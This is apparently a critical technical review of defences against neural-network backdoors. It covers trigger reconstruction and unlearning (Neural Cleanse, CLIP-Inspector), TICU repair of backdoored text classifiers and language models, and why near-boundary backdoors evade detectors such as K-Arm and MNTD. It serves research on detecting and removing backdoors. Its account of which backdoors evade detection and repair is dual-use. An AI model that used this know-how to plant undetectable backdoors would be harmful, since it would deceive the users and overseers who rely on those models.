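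Fine-tuning on the reconstructed trigger removed the backdoor almost as well as fine-tuning on the original for digits and traffic signs, but left a noticeable part of it in the two face-recognition networks. Among the four networks with a white-square trigger, the higher the neuron overlap, the lower the remaining attack success rate (ASR). This order would occur by chance one time in 24, and the networks also differ in size and training data, so it is only weak evidence that a closer reconstruction removes more of the backdoor.

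The Trojan Attack models are only weak evidence that a poor reconstruction is good enough, because repairing them barely required a trigger. Their reconstructions were by far the worst of the six, sharing only about a tenth of the important neurons with the original triggers, yet the repair reduced the ASR to 3.7% and 0%. Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone reduced it to 10.9% and 0%, so the reconstructed trigger contributed about seven percentage points in one model and nothing in the other.

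Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two attacks work. The Trojan Attack builds its backdoor on a few chosen neurons, which ordinary training on clean pictures may be enough to reset. Training on poisoned data, as in *BadNets*, updates every layer and is much harder to undo.

### Pruning with the same trigger

Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed trigger to decide which neurons to switch off. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on pictures with the reconstructed trigger than on clean ones, then switched them off from the top of the list until the network no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger.

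This worked fairly well on traffic signs. Switching off 30% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The reconstructed trigger's ASR fell together with the original trigger's, so a defender could have used the first to estimate the second.

In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, switching off 30% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Pruning removes only the neurons identified using the reconstructed trigger, and in this model the original trigger mostly used other neurons. A real defender, who doesn't have the original trigger, would see only the 10.1% and might well deploy the network.

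Testing with the reconstructed trigger is misleading because the repair used the same trigger. That trigger determined which neurons to remove, so a low attack success rate for it shows only that the pruning worked as designed. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since a network trained to ignore a pattern will probably ignore it whether or not the backdoor is gone. Even testing with the attacker's own trigger is incomplete. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that other patterns could still activate backdoors after fine-tuning on the original trigger.

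Fine-tuning left this model with an attack success rate of 3.7%, far lower than pruning did. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works better because training determines which weights to change. That may be true, but fine-tuning on clean images alone would have produced most of the improvement in this model.

### Several triggers for one class

Running the trigger search again on the repaired network is a more informative check, and it can also reveal further triggers. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with nine triggers for the same target class, each a white 4-by-4 square. The squares were in the four corners, along the four edges and in the centre, and each had an attack success rate above 90%.

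The search returns one pattern per class, so the first round of detection and repair removed only one of the nine triggers. After three rounds, all nine had an ASR below 5%. The same test on the other three white-square tasks also brought every trigger below 5%. The later rounds must have weakened several triggers at once, possibly because the squares differed only in position, so the network may have used some of the same neurons to detect them. Nine triggers with nothing in common might take more rounds.

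The repair also worked when the attacker had planted a separate backdoor for each of the 43 signs, which was too many for the outlier test to detect. Fine-tuning on every label's reconstructed pattern reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Repairing labels that have no backdoor does little harm. When Wang and colleagues also repaired the labels that their detector had flagged by mistake, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

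Zhou and colleagues tested multiple copies of a single trigger on a face-recognition network. The trigger was a small round British flag that could appear anywhere in the picture. After the *Neural Cleanse* repair, the flag had an ASR of 6.49%. Of the pictures that had set off the backdoor before the repair, 21% of those with two flags and 41% of those with three still did so afterwards. The repair had evidently weakened the network's response to the flag without removing it, and several copies together were often enough to set off the backdoor. This was a hard case for *Neural Cleanse*, because a fixed mask can't represent a trigger whose position varies.

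### Newer controls in CLIP-Inspector

Training on correctly labeled pictures with any disturbance might make a network more robust in general, and the reconstructed trigger might work no better than another pattern. The comparison by Wang and colleagues does not rule this out. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested it with two further controls in *CLIP-Inspector*.

One study looked at companies that pay someone else to adapt CLIP to their own classes. The provider leaves the main parts of CLIP unchanged and trains a small additional network that adjusts each class's text description to the picture. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor into this network. Some of the triggers in the study were faint changes to the whole picture, which a search for a small mask is poorly suited to find. An adapted version of *Neural Cleanse* did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.495.

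CLIP-Inspector has no mask. For each class $c$, it searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that can be added to any picture:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq c}\, l_k(x+\delta) \Big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here $l_k$ is the score of class $k$, and the bracket is class $c$'s lead over its strongest competitor. The limit on $\delta$ prevents any pixel from changing by more than 4 of the 255 brightness levels. The search makes one pass over a set $D$ of 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside the candidate classes. A class is suspicious if its perturbation works on most pictures and the search quickly reaches a large lead. This test judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973.

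To repair the model, Jindal and colleagues add the perturbation for the most suspicious class to correctly labelled pictures from the company's own task, then fine-tune the model on them. They don't mention also using clean pictures, but average accuracy barely changed, from 80.6% to 80.8%. The perturbation is so faint that the training pictures are nearly clean anyway. The average also covers many classes, so it would hardly change if the model became worse at recognising one of them.

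The controls used no trigger, random noise, or a pattern that the same search had produced for a class without a backdoor, instead of the reconstructed trigger. The attack success rates (ASR) are averages over ten datasets.

| Attack | Before | Clean pictures only | Random noise | Pattern for wrong class | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
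| BadCLIP, adaptive | 64.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Blended image | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| SIBA | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Warp | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |
| Average | 84.4% | 64.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 6.1% |

General robustness explains part of the effect, since fine-tuning on noise or wrong-class patterns worked better on average than fine-tuning on clean pictures. But the models still assigned about half of the triggered pictures to the target class, compared with 6% after fine-tuning on the reconstructed trigger. SIBA, an attack with a faint trigger on a small share of the pixels, is the exception, because clean pictures alone reduced its attack success rate to 8.3%. Like the results for the Trojan Attack models, its result is therefore little evidence of the value of a good reconstruction.

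The warp is more informative because the reconstruction can't match the trigger's form. The original trigger moves pixels by amounts that vary across the picture, while the reconstruction adds the same faint pattern to every picture. Fine-tuning on the reconstruction still reduced the ASR to 5.3%, while every control left it at 70% or more, so in this setting a pattern with the right effect was enough. The result may not carry over to a backdoor spread through a whole network, because the repair only had to change the small added network. For backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, Jindal and colleagues report detection results but no repair.

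### A different loss for text classifiers

Chapagain and colleagues apply the idea to text classifiers, where a trigger may be a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. Their method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), compares each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{reg}}.$$

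$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on clean texts. $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two copies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. $L_{\text{rep}}$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the two copies. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the squared distance between the new weights and those of the backdoored model.

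*Neural Cleanse* trains the network to give a picture containing the trigger its correct label. TICU instead trains the model to make the same prediction with the trigger as without it. This also penalises the model if the trigger shifts its prediction to another wrong class, which gradient ascent does not prevent. TICU also penalises changes to the weights, and this penalty was surprisingly important given that it keeps the model close to the backdoored one. In one test with the language model Qwen2, removing it raised the share of triggered texts classified as the target class from 9% to 41%.

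Chapagain and colleagues ran tests on BERT and DistilBERT, two older and smaller language models, and on versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 with about 7 billion weights each. For the larger three, they trained only about 0.3% of the weights. The five models, three datasets and three attacks made 45 combinations. They mainly measured how close the repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts came to that of a model trained from scratch on clean data. That model's accuracy is a better benchmark than perfect accuracy, because rewriting a sentence to fit an unusual structure can make it harder for any model to classify.

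TICU came closer to a model trained from scratch than the best competing method did in 30 of the 45 combinations. On film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, the repaired LLaMA-2 was 79.4% accurate, compared with 79.0% for the model trained from scratch. But on news articles with the same kind of trigger, the repaired Mistral was only 46.8% accurate, compared with 78.5% for the model trained from scratch, and it still assigned 69% of the triggered texts from other classes to the target class.

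Chapagain and colleagues estimated the trigger for TICU from the poisoned data, rather than reconstructing it from the model. They used an existing clustering method, CUBE, to pick out suspicious texts, then took the words, phrases or structures that were unusually common in them. A defender who has only the finished model can't do this. The researchers also ran no comparison with the true trigger, so it is unclear whether failures like the one with Mistral come from a poor estimate of the trigger or from the training method itself.

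## What it means for a backdoor to lie near the decision boundary

Tang and colleagues expect trigger-guided unlearning to become less effective when triggered images lie close to the decision boundary. Other researchers also connect backdoors with closeness to the boundary, but some of them mean that clean images are close to it, which makes a backdoor easier to find. Testing Tang and colleagues' claim requires knowing which images are close to the boundary, and in which model.

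### Clean pictures close to the target class

In a backdoored network, a small change is enough to move a clean picture into the target class. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three labels, A, B and C, that lie side by side along a line. In a clean network, a picture from C has to cross all of B to reach A. A backdoor with target A adds a second dimension, which measures how strongly the picture shows the trigger. Above a certain height in this dimension, the network labels every picture A, wherever it lies on the line. Every picture from B or C can therefore reach A by moving straight up, no farther than the size of the trigger.

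*Neural Cleanse* relies on this closeness, because the nearer the clean pictures are to the target class, the more its small mask stands out.

In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the effect visible by mapping a network's predictions. They treated three clean pictures, such as a frog, a ship and a dog, as points in space and took the plane through them, where every point is a mixture of the three pictures. They ran the network on a grid of these mixtures, extending well beyond the originals, and coloured each point by its predicted label. In clean networks, the labels of the three pictures covered large areas. Those areas were smaller in networks with any of seven kinds of backdoor, and the target label filled much of the space around them.

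One of their two detection scores is the Rényi entropy of the areas,

$$H = \frac{1}{1-10}\,\ln \sum_k p_k^{10},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the plane with label $k$. If ten labels share the plane equally, $H$ is 2.30. If one label covers 70% of it, $H$ drops to about 0.40, almost regardless of how the others divide the rest. A low score therefore points to a backdoor, and the label with the largest area is the likely target.

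The distance to the target class depends on how one measures changes to a picture. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) altered clean pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, until backdoored networks misclassified them, changing no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. In networks with a blended trigger, only 0.2% of the altered pictures ended up in the target class, compared with about 1% if the errors were spread evenly across classes. For patches and warps, the share was at most about 5%, and some other classes received just as many pictures. A white square alters few pixels, but it turns dark pixels white, which a limit of 8 levels rules out. The target class can therefore be close for the search in *Neural Cleanse* but out of reach for a search that limits the change to each pixel.

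*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) uses closeness to the boundary in another sense, to describe training images that a clean model classified with low confidence before the attacker poisoned them.

### Where ordinary triggers send a picture

Adding an ordinary trigger usually moves a picture into the target class, far from the decision boundary. In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) measured this distance with the certified radius, the radius of the largest ball around a picture within which the network's label stays the same. They estimated it by adding random noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered pictures. The table gives average radii for three of their six triggers, including "L2 inv", a nearly invisible pattern.

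| Dataset | Clean pictures | Patch | Blended image | L2 inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.596 |
| German traffic signs | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.239 |
| House numbers | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.893 |
| Flowers | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.269 |

Across five datasets and six triggers, triggered pictures had a larger average radius than clean ones in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was the L2 inv trigger on traffic signs. The differences may be larger than measured, because several averages are exactly 0.893 with almost no spread, which suggests that the method could not return a higher value.

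Results from attacks on the pictures support the same conclusion. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gradient-based attack needed many more steps to change the label of a triggered picture than that of a clean one. In their own experiments, they allowed 15 steps for triggered pictures and 5 for clean ones. Between 20% and 50% of the triggered pictures returned to their original class. Inside the network, the changes pointed away from the direction that represents the trigger, so the extra steps seem to undo the trigger.

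Some researchers assume this distance. Abad and colleagues treat it as standard that small changes to a triggered picture do not undo the backdoor. They argue that any backdoor meant for realistic use meets this condition because it has to survive resizing and JPEG compression.

### Near the boundary in two models at once

The backdoors that Tang and colleagues study are unusual because their triggered images lie close to the decision boundary, both in the backdoored model and in a clean model trained for the same task. This report uses "near-boundary backdoor" only in this sense.

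Both models matter because a backdoor is a disagreement between them. Suppose there are only two labels, "stop" and "speed limit 50", and the target is "speed limit 50". On a stop sign with the trigger, the backdoored model gives the target a probability $p_b$ above 0.5, and the clean model gives it a probability $p_P$ below 0.5. The output gap is the difference between them:

$$p_b - p_P = (p_b - 0.5) + (0.5 - p_P)$$

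The gap is the sum of the two models' distances from a tie, so it is small only when both models are close to a tie. If the backdoored model gives the target class a probability of 51% and the clean model gives it 1%, the picture is near the backdoored model's boundary but far from the clean model's, and the gap is 0.50.

These distances are differences in probability, whereas the certified radius measures changes to the picture. A larger distance usually comes with a larger radius, but not always. If a network's output changes steeply, a small alteration can push a picture across the boundary even when the network was 99% confident about it.

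A triggered picture can closely resemble the original and still have a small output gap because, as Tang and colleagues point out, real networks are not ideal. An ideal clean model would give two nearly identical pictures nearly identical outputs. It would confidently label both of them "stop", so the backdoored model's output on the triggered picture would have to differ sharply from the clean model's. But adversarial examples show that a real network's output can differ greatly between two pictures that look the same to a person, so a picture very like a clean stop sign can still lie near a clean model's decision boundary.

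One weakness of a near-boundary backdoor is that its predictions are not confident, so a user could refuse to act on any prediction below a certain confidence. Tang and colleagues tried this with a clean model for handwritten digits, replacing every answer with a confidence below 0.8 by "unknown". Accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.61%. They consider this a serious loss, since 98.61% is 11 standard deviations below the average accuracy of 200 clean models, and they expect a larger loss on harder tasks. A user who can pass the "unknown" pictures to a person might still find the loss acceptable.

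Noise may also weaken the attack. Tang and colleagues accept that a little noise could flip the label of a picture near the decision boundary, but reply that it could also flip the clean model's label. They may be right, but that does not make the attack more reliable.

### Backdoor distance

Tang and colleagues needed to measure how similar a backdoored model's task is to the normal one, because they expected similar tasks to be harder to tell apart. They describe a task by how often each combination of picture and label occurs. In the normal task, a picture of a stop sign occurs with the label "stop". The backdoor task contains nearly the same combinations, plus pictures of stop signs with the trigger added and the label "speed limit 50".

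The distance between the two tasks $D_P$ and $D_b$ is

$$d(D_P, D_b) = \sup_h \Big( \mathbb{E}_{D_P}\,h(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\,h(x,y) \Big),$$

where $h$ assigns each combination of picture $x$ and label $y$ a score between 0 and 1. The supremum means choosing the scores so that their averages under the two tasks differ as much as possible. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have no combination in common. If triggered pictures make up 1% of the backdoor task and never occur in normal data, the best choice gives every triggered picture a 0 and everything else a 1. The averages are then 0.99 and 1, and the distance is 0.01.

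Three quantities determine a backdoor's distance from the decision boundary. One is $\beta$, which measures how often triggered pictures appear in the backdoor task relative to how often their clean versions appear in normal data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor applied to a single class with 5,000 training pictures, so $\beta = 0.1$ meant adding 500 poisoned ones.

The number $\kappa$ describes how much rarer triggered pictures are than their clean versions in normal data. If $\kappa$ is 20, the clean versions are 20 times as common. A trigger that no ordinary photograph would contain has a large $\kappa$, while $\kappa$ is small if the triggered picture could easily be an ordinary photograph.

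The remaining quantity, $S$, is the total extra output probability that the backdoored model gives to labels, counting only those to which it gives more than the clean model does. With two labels and the same mix of triggered pictures in both tasks, $S$ is the average output gap.

A backdoor that affects only stop signs changes a smaller part of the task than one that affects every sign. To compare the two fairly, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of normal data on which the backdoor works. They call the result $\alpha$ and estimate it from $m$ triggered pictures $\tilde{x}_i$:

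$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_y \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\beta\,p_b(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)}{Z} - \frac{p_P(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $p_b$ and $p_P$ are the probabilities that the backdoored and clean models give label $y$, and $Z$ rescales the backdoor task so that its probabilities add up to one. The term with $p_b$ measures how common the triggered picture with label $y$ is in the backdoor task, and the term with $p_P$ measures the same for the normal task. The maximum keeps only the labels that are more common in the backdoor task than in the normal one. Tang and colleagues omit the factor $1/m$, but without it $\alpha$ would grow with the number of pictures.

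Since $\alpha$ can't exceed $\beta/Z$, and $Z$ is close to 1, they report $\alpha/\beta$, which runs from 0 to about 1. This makes the distances look far larger than they are. For a CIFAR-10 backdoor that works on a tenth of the data, with $\alpha/\beta = 0.98$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the actual distance between the tasks is 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.01.

### Two backdoors that always succeed

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "stop" and "speed limit 50". When a stop sign carries an ordinary trigger, the clean model gives "speed limit 50" a probability of 0.01 and the backdoored model gives it 0.99. With a near-boundary trigger, the clean model gives it 0.45 and the backdoored model 0.55. The label changes in both cases, so both backdoors have an ASR of 100%, but the output gap is 0.98 for the ordinary trigger and 0.10 for the near-boundary one.

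Suppose $\kappa = 21.5$ and the backdoor works on a tenth of the data. If $\beta = 1/\kappa \approx 0.047$, triggered pictures are equally common in the backdoor and normal tasks. The tasks then differ only in their labels, $Z = 1$, and $\alpha/\beta$ equals the output gap.

If $\beta$ is 0.1, triggered pictures are 2.15 times as common in the backdoor task as in normal data, and $Z$ is about 1.005. For the near-boundary backdoor, the label "speed limit 50" contributes 0.55/1.005 − 0.45/2.15, or about 0.34, and "stop" contributes 0.45/1.005 − 0.55/2.15, or about 0.19. The total is 0.53, more than five times the output gap.

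| $\kappa$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$, ordinary backdoor | $\alpha/\beta$, near-boundary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 0.047 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 21.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 395 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The last row uses the $\kappa$ that Tang and colleagues measured for a small patch. At that value, triggered pictures are so rare in normal data that their presence alone separates the tasks, and the models' outputs hardly matter. A backdoor near the decision boundary therefore has a small backdoor distance only if triggered pictures are also fairly common in normal data and the attacker does not add too many of them.

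### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Tang and colleagues estimated $\alpha/\beta$ for their own near-boundary backdoor and five earlier kinds of backdoor. The table shows their results for $\beta = 0.1$, with $\kappa$ converted from the logarithms they report. Trigger size is the average L2 norm of the change a trigger makes, where the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

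| Backdoor | ASR | Trigger size | $\kappa$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 99.97% | 2.37 | 395 | 0.98 |
| Wave pattern over the full image | 98.10% | 2.72 | 424 | 0.99 |
| Latent-space | 83.38% | 2.86 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of two ordinary pictures | 86.69% | 17.37 | 61 million | 1.00 |
| Different for each picture | 98.09% | 5.96 | 45,000 | 1.00 |
| Near-boundary | 99.85% | 3.13 | 21.5 | 0.37 |

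The latent-space backdoor keeps the network's internal activations on triggered pictures similar to those on clean ones. It comes closer to the normal task than the other earlier kinds, but its ASR is the lowest in the table. The near-boundary backdoor has the smallest distance and succeeds almost as often as the patch. The patch changes the pixels less than the near-boundary trigger does, yet its $\kappa$ is far higher, so a small change to the pixels does not guarantee an ordinary-looking picture.

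Rajabi and colleagues trained networks to move triggered pictures towards the boundary and clean ones away from it. This made the triggers harder for their detector to spot, but clean accuracy fell below 50%. Tang and colleagues list no clean accuracies beside their success rates, so their comparison does not show whether a near-boundary backdoor causes a similar drop.

The same comparison gives $S$ for two of the backdoors at lower values of $\beta$. The near-boundary backdoor had an $S$ of 0.32 at $\beta = 0.01$, with an ASR of still 92.83%. With two labels, that would be a move from 0.34 to 0.66, much wider than the move from 0.45 to 0.55 in the example. The latent-space backdoor had a lower $S$, 0.23, but it worked on only 33% of pictures. A backdoor that mostly fails also leaves the two models' outputs similar, so a low $S$ means little without a high ASR.

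### How reliable the numbers are

Estimating $\kappa$ is the most delicate step because nobody can count how often a particular picture occurs in the world. Tang and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generative network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. For each of 100 clean and 100 triggered pictures, they searched for the numbers that would make the network produce it. These numbers come from a normal distribution, so they could use the numbers' probability as a proxy for the picture's probability and compare the two groups.

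They also needed the relative sizes of the two regions that contain the clean and the triggered pictures. From each of 32 starting pictures, they moved in 256 directions and measured how far they could go before leaving the region. They then multiplied the ratio of the average distances by the ratio of the probabilities.

Both steps can introduce error. A generator trained on normal photographs may be unable to reproduce a triggered one exactly, in which case the random numbers correspond to a slightly different picture. The ratio of distances is also a doubtful measure of relative size. A colour picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and volume in 3,072 dimensions grows with the 3,072nd power of width, so a region 1% wider in every direction has more than ten trillion times the volume.

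The reported values can be checked against a theorem in the same paper, which says that

$$\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-S}{\kappa} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}.$$

Tang and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the arithmetic is short. $S$ is never negative, so the lower limit is smallest when $S$ is 0. Dividing by $\beta$ then gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{Z} - \frac{1}{\kappa\beta}.$$

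The backdoors affected one of ten equally common classes, which makes $Z$ about 1.01. Two reported values are below their lower limits: 0.37 for the near-boundary backdoor, where the limit is 0.53, and 0.67 for the latent-space backdoor, where the limit is 0.81. The other four values fall within about 0.01 of the permitted range.

This limit follows from the formula for $\alpha$. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so without the maximum, the terms for one picture would add up to $\beta/Z - 1/\kappa$. Replacing negative terms with zero can only raise the total, so no outputs of the two models could produce 0.37 with a $\kappa$ of 21.5.

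Leaving out $S$ is convenient and also necessary, because the theorem's stronger lower limit, which includes $S$, is wrong. In the two-label example with $\beta = 0.1$, $S$ is 0.10 and the theorem gives a lower limit of 0.58 for $\alpha/\beta$, but the exact value is 0.53. The proof uses an inequality that fails for any label to which the backdoored model gives a nonzero probability lower than the clean model's.

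A fairly small error in $\kappa$ could explain the mismatch. The near-boundary value of 0.37 would be possible if $\kappa$ were 16 or less, and the latent-space value of 0.67 if it were 31 or less. Tang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ in a way that makes errors of this size unsurprising, and they could also have made a mistake elsewhere in the calculation.

The order of the backdoors is more trustworthy than the values themselves. On traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and faces, the near-boundary backdoor again had the smallest values, between 0.35 and 0.41, followed by the latent-space one at 0.61 to 0.66. All the others were at 0.92 or above. The order would also hold after a correction on CIFAR-10 if the near-boundary backdoor's outputs were about as similar at $\beta = 0.1$ as the lower values of $\beta$ suggest. Its corrected value would then be close to 0.53, well below 0.81, the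 lowest value the latent-space backdoor could have. The 0.37 therefore does not show that a near-boundary backdoor is only about a third as far from the normal task as a patch.

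## The argument that near-boundary backdoors resist trigger-guided unlearning

Tang and colleagues reach their conclusion about trigger-guided unlearning in three sentences of an appendix. This kind of unlearning depends on a trigger that a detector has reconstructed, detectors do badly when the backdoor distance is small, and so the unlearning becomes less effective too. They ran no unlearning experiment. With the link to the decision boundary filled in, the argument runs as follows:

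1. If triggered pictures lie near the decision boundary in both the backdoored and the clean model, the output gap is small.
2. A small output gap makes the backdoor hard to detect and its trigger hard to reconstruct.
3. Trigger-guided unlearning needs a good reconstruction.
4. Trigger-guided unlearning is therefore less effective against near-boundary backdoors.

In the main text, Tang and colleagues write that unlearning methods "exhibit minor efficacy" on these backdoors and cite the appendix as evidence. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they say that they have taken only a first step towards understanding unlearning and that it needs comprehensive study.

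*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) did test unlearning with reconstructed triggers, but on a different kind of backdoor, not the near-boundary backdoors of 2022. Four of the earlier paper's five authors also worked on the 2023 paper.

### How small the output gap is

Triggered pictures near the boundary have a small output gap almost by definition. With two labels, the gap is the sum of the two models' distances from a tie. With more labels there are exceptions, because the top labels can tie at different probabilities in the two models. If the backdoored model gives 45% each to "stop" and "speed limit 50", and the clean model gives 20% to each, the picture can lie on the boundary in both models while the gap is 0.25.

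Tang and colleagues derive the small gap from the backdoor distance instead. As before, $\alpha$ is that distance divided by the share of normal data on which the backdoor works. The number $\beta$ measures how often triggered pictures appear in the backdoor task, and $\kappa$ how much rarer they are than their clean versions in normal data. Their Lemma 7 states that if $\beta = 1/\kappa$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,p_b(t \mid \tilde{x}) - \mathbb{E}\,p_P(t \mid \tilde{x}) \;\le\; \alpha\kappa,$$

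where the left-hand side is the average output gap for the target class $t$.

As in the earlier two-label example, the tasks then differ only in their labels, and $\alpha\kappa$ equals $S$, the total extra probability that the backdoored model gives to the labels it makes more likely. The target class's gain is at most $S$.

The detection experiments do not meet this condition. On CIFAR-10, $1/\kappa$ is about 0.046 for the near-boundary backdoor and 0.0025 for the patch, but Tang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for every attack. The inequality still holds for a larger $\beta$, but it is useless when the limit $\alpha\kappa$ exceeds 1, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. With $\kappa = 21.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when $\alpha/\beta$ exceeds 0.47.

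A tighter limit, which Tang and colleagues do not give, takes one more line. Whenever $\beta$ is at least $1/\kappa$, their own proofs imply that $\beta/Z$ is also at least $1/\kappa$. The target class's contribution to $\alpha$ therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\beta\,p_b}{Z} - \frac{p_P}{\kappa} \;\ge\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\,(p_b - p_P),$$

and the average gap can't exceed $Z\alpha/\beta$. Since $Z$ is close to 1, the reported value of $\alpha/\beta$ is itself roughly an upper limit on the gap. A small distance thus guarantees a small gap. The reverse is false, since a gap of 0.10 went with an $\alpha/\beta$ of 0.53 in the earlier two-label example.

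One measurement comes close to the lemma's condition. At $\beta = 0.05$, the near-boundary backdoor had an ASR of 99.21% and an $\alpha/\beta$ of 0.34, so its average output gap was at most about 0.34. The corresponding limit for the patch was 0.98. A gap of 0.34 is much smaller than that of an ordinary backdoor, but with two labels it could mean that the trigger raises the target label's probability from 33% to 67%, which is not right at the boundary.

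### Six detectors and 5,600 models

Tang and colleagues tested detection on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and VGGFace2, a collection of faces. For each dataset, they trained 200 clean models, plus 200 backdoored models for each of six attacks. Every backdoor made the model classify triggered pictures from one randomly chosen class as another, with an attack success rate above 80%.

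In each test, a detector had to tell 200 backdoored models from 200 clean ones. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

They used K-Arm instead of Neural Cleanse because K-Arm's inventors had reported much better results. ABS also searches for a trigger, but it starts from single neurons that can switch the label. MNTD looks for inputs on which backdoored and clean models give the most different outputs. TND compares two kinds of perturbation that change a model's answers. SCAn and AC check whether the activations for one class fall into two separate groups. This requires some triggered pictures, so a defender who has only the model and clean pictures can't use either method.

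K-Arm's accuracy was 95.5% to 100% on patches, but only 57.25% to 64.75% on near-boundary backdoors. MNTD's accuracy fell further, from at least 97.75% to at most 54.75%. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for four of the six detectors.

| Backdoor | $\alpha/\beta$ | K-Arm | ABS | MNTD | SCAn | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wave pattern over the full image | 0.99 | 61.75% | 95.50% | 99.75% | 100% | 1.00 |
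| Latent-space | 0.67 | 79.50% | 59.75% | 86.00% | 70.25% | 0.72 |
| Mixture of two ordinary pictures | 1.00 | 57.25% | 62.75% | 100% | 95.25% | 1.00 |
| Different for each picture | 1.00 | 80.25% | 58.75% | 98.25% | 74.25% | 0.97 |
| Near-boundary | 0.37 | 59.25% | 51.00% | 51.25% | 63.25% | 0.27 |

The last column is the detectability, which Tang and colleagues define as

$$\gamma = 2\,|\mathrm{acc} - 0.5|,$$

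where acc is the accuracy of the best of the six detectors. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. SCAn was the best detector for the near-boundary backdoor on CIFAR-10, and its 63.25% becomes a detectability of 0.27.

Across the six attacks and four collections, the correlation between $\alpha/\beta$ and detectability was 0.98, and the two measures differed by 0.045 on average. The 24 data points provide less evidence than that number usually would, because each attack gave similar values on all four collections. Four of the attacks also score near the maximum on both measures, so the correlation depends mostly on the latent-space and near-boundary backdoors scoring lower, in the same order on both.

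In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues varied the distance within a single attack. They made near-boundary backdoors on CIFAR-10 with nine intended distances, trained 200 models for each, and tested them with SCAn and K-Arm. Detectability rose with the estimated distance, again with a correlation of 0.98, but the average difference between the two was larger, at 0.08. At the smaller distances, detectability was lower than the distance, which they attribute to the lack of a good detector for these backdoors. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between attacks because its backdoors all came from the same procedure.

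### Why K-Arm fails

The 0.98 uses the best detector for each attack, so it doesn't measure how well trigger inversion works. MNTD was the best detector on every collection for three of the attacks: the latent-space backdoor, the mixture of two pictures, and the trigger that differs for each picture. MNTD doesn't reconstruct a trigger that a defender could use to repair the model.

Tang and colleagues don't separately report how K-Arm's accuracy varies with distance. Calculated from their tables, the correlation is only 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.16 and 0.24 on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.58 for ABS and 0.97 for MNTD. Each correlation comes from six points, so only the large difference between K-Arm and MNTD means much.

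K-Arm's correlation is low because it also fails on backdoors that are as far from the normal task as possible. It scored 61.75% on the wave pattern and 57.25% on the mixture of two pictures, compared with 59.25% on the near-boundary backdoor. The wave pattern and the mixture have an $\alpha/\beta$ of 0.99 and 1.00, so closeness to the normal task can't explain why K-Arm fails on them. The form of their triggers can explain it, because K-Arm looks for a small pattern and these triggers cover the whole picture. *UNICORN* also attributes the poor results of earlier search methods to their assumption of a small, fixed pixel pattern.

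The near-boundary trigger has the same property. Its changes are faint but can affect the whole picture. A neural network generates the trigger from each picture, so it can also vary from one picture to the next.

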